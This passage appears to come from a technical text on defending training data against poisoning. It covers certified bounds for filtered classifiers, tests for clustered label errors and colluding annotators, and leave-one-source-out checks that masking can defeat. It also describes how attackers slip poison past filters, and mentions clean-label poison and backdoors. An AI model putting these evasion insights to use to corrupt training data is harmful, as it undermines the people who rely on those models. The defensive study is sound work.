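Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, were the first to calculate such bounds for classifiers that filter out unusual examples before training. Their attacker sees the clean data and adds poison equal to a share ε of it. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss, so its loss cannot exceed that of any other classifier θ on the same data. The defender can therefore choose any θ and calculate

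loss on clean data ≤ θ's loss on clean data + ε × θ's highest loss on any example the filter lets through.

Suppose θ has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything that passes the filter. With ε = 30 per cent, the upper bound is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. Each misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so at most 8 per cent of clean examples can be wrong. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ with the lowest upper bound by repeatedly finding the most damaging example for the current θ and then adjusting θ to fit that example better. The examples they find also form an attack, so the same calculation gives a lower bound as well.

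With 30 per cent poison, they certified an error of at most 7 per cent for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and at most 10 per cent for telling photographs of dogs from fish. No attack they tried pushed the error on either task above 4 per cent. Film reviews were much easier to attack, and 3 per cent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. The reviews contained almost 90,000 different words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, which let the attacker build harmful examples that still passed the filter.

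The certificates for the two image tasks assume a filter that uses the true centre of each class, which no real defender knows. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift them and get more extreme examples through. With 30 per cent poison, the error reached 40 per cent on the digits, far above the certified 7 per cent, and 22 per cent on the photographs. With 5 per cent poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both tasks were safe.

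The bounds also assume that the training data represents future data well and that the filter discards little important data. Calculating the bounds requires clean data, so a defender has to do it at the design stage, on a trusted dataset similar to the real one. The method does not cover neural networks, for which vote certificates are an alternative.

A certificate holds only inside the corruption model, so it can't replace the attack test. If the testers find no way to break the model's rules, the worst case probably lies between the damage from their best attack and the certificate's bound. Without a certificate, the defender has only the lower bound that the attack gives.

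### Signs of misfit in the data

The training data may also contain signs that the noise model is wrong. One sign is a negative error estimate, and three others can be checked without assuming a noise rate.

**Errors cluster by topic or source.** If an audit finds that 10 per cent of all labels are wrong, a sample of 100 labels from one vendor should contain about 10 errors, give or take 3. A vendor with 25 errors does not fit random classification noise. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and Yang, 2021) provides tests for whether flip rates differ between classes. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) tests whether errors depend on the example as well as its class. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that such a test found this dependence in the clothing photographs of Clothing1M.

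Clustered errors rule out the mildest noise models but do not prove intent, since honest people also make more mistakes on hard examples. A random audit can miss a small cluster. If an attacker mislabels 100 examples in a million, an audit of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of including none of them. Clean-label poison leaves no wrong labels to find. Testing many groups for clustering also produces false alarms, about 50 for every 1,000 groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

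Unusually high agreement between two workers can mean that they copied answers or used the same tool. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a way to find colluding raters by looking for strong dependence between their ratings across tasks.

But skilled workers also agree with each other. Two honest workers with 99 per cent accuracy would give the same answer on 98 per cent of two-class items. To tell skill from collusion, the company needs to know how accurate the workers are, and *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) states that nobody can detect collusion without some true labels. Agreement rates also miss workers who collude on only a few tasks. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) recommends assigning tasks at random and shuffling their ID numbers, so that workers can't collude by a rule such as giving one answer for odd numbers and another for even.

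Many projects look only for workers who agree too little with the others. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) had eight workers label each Reddit post and removed anyone who matched the majority of the other seven less than 25 per cent of the time. This catches people who don't read the posts, but not colluders who form the majority.

The defender retrains without each source in turn and compares the models. A large change shows that the result depends heavily on the omitted source, but it doesn't show that the source is hostile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes (one or two in 50,000) could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models. This can happen without an attacker if two models have nearly equal scores.

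Data can still be poisoned when removing a source changes nothing, because one bad source can hide another. Suppose honest workers label 40 copies of a message as spam, and two hostile vendors each label 50 copies as legitimate. If only one vendor is removed, "legitimate" still wins by 50 to 40, so the attack shows up only when both are removed. Statisticians call this masking. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) showed that masking can cause methods that add up the effects of removing individual points to fail, even in simple regression. The method that passed all the paper's tests removes the most influential point, refits the model and repeats. In the example, removing the first vendor cuts the lead from 60 to 10, and removing the second reverses the result.

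Leaving out sources also fails to reveal a backdoor if the defender compares the models only on ordinary inputs.
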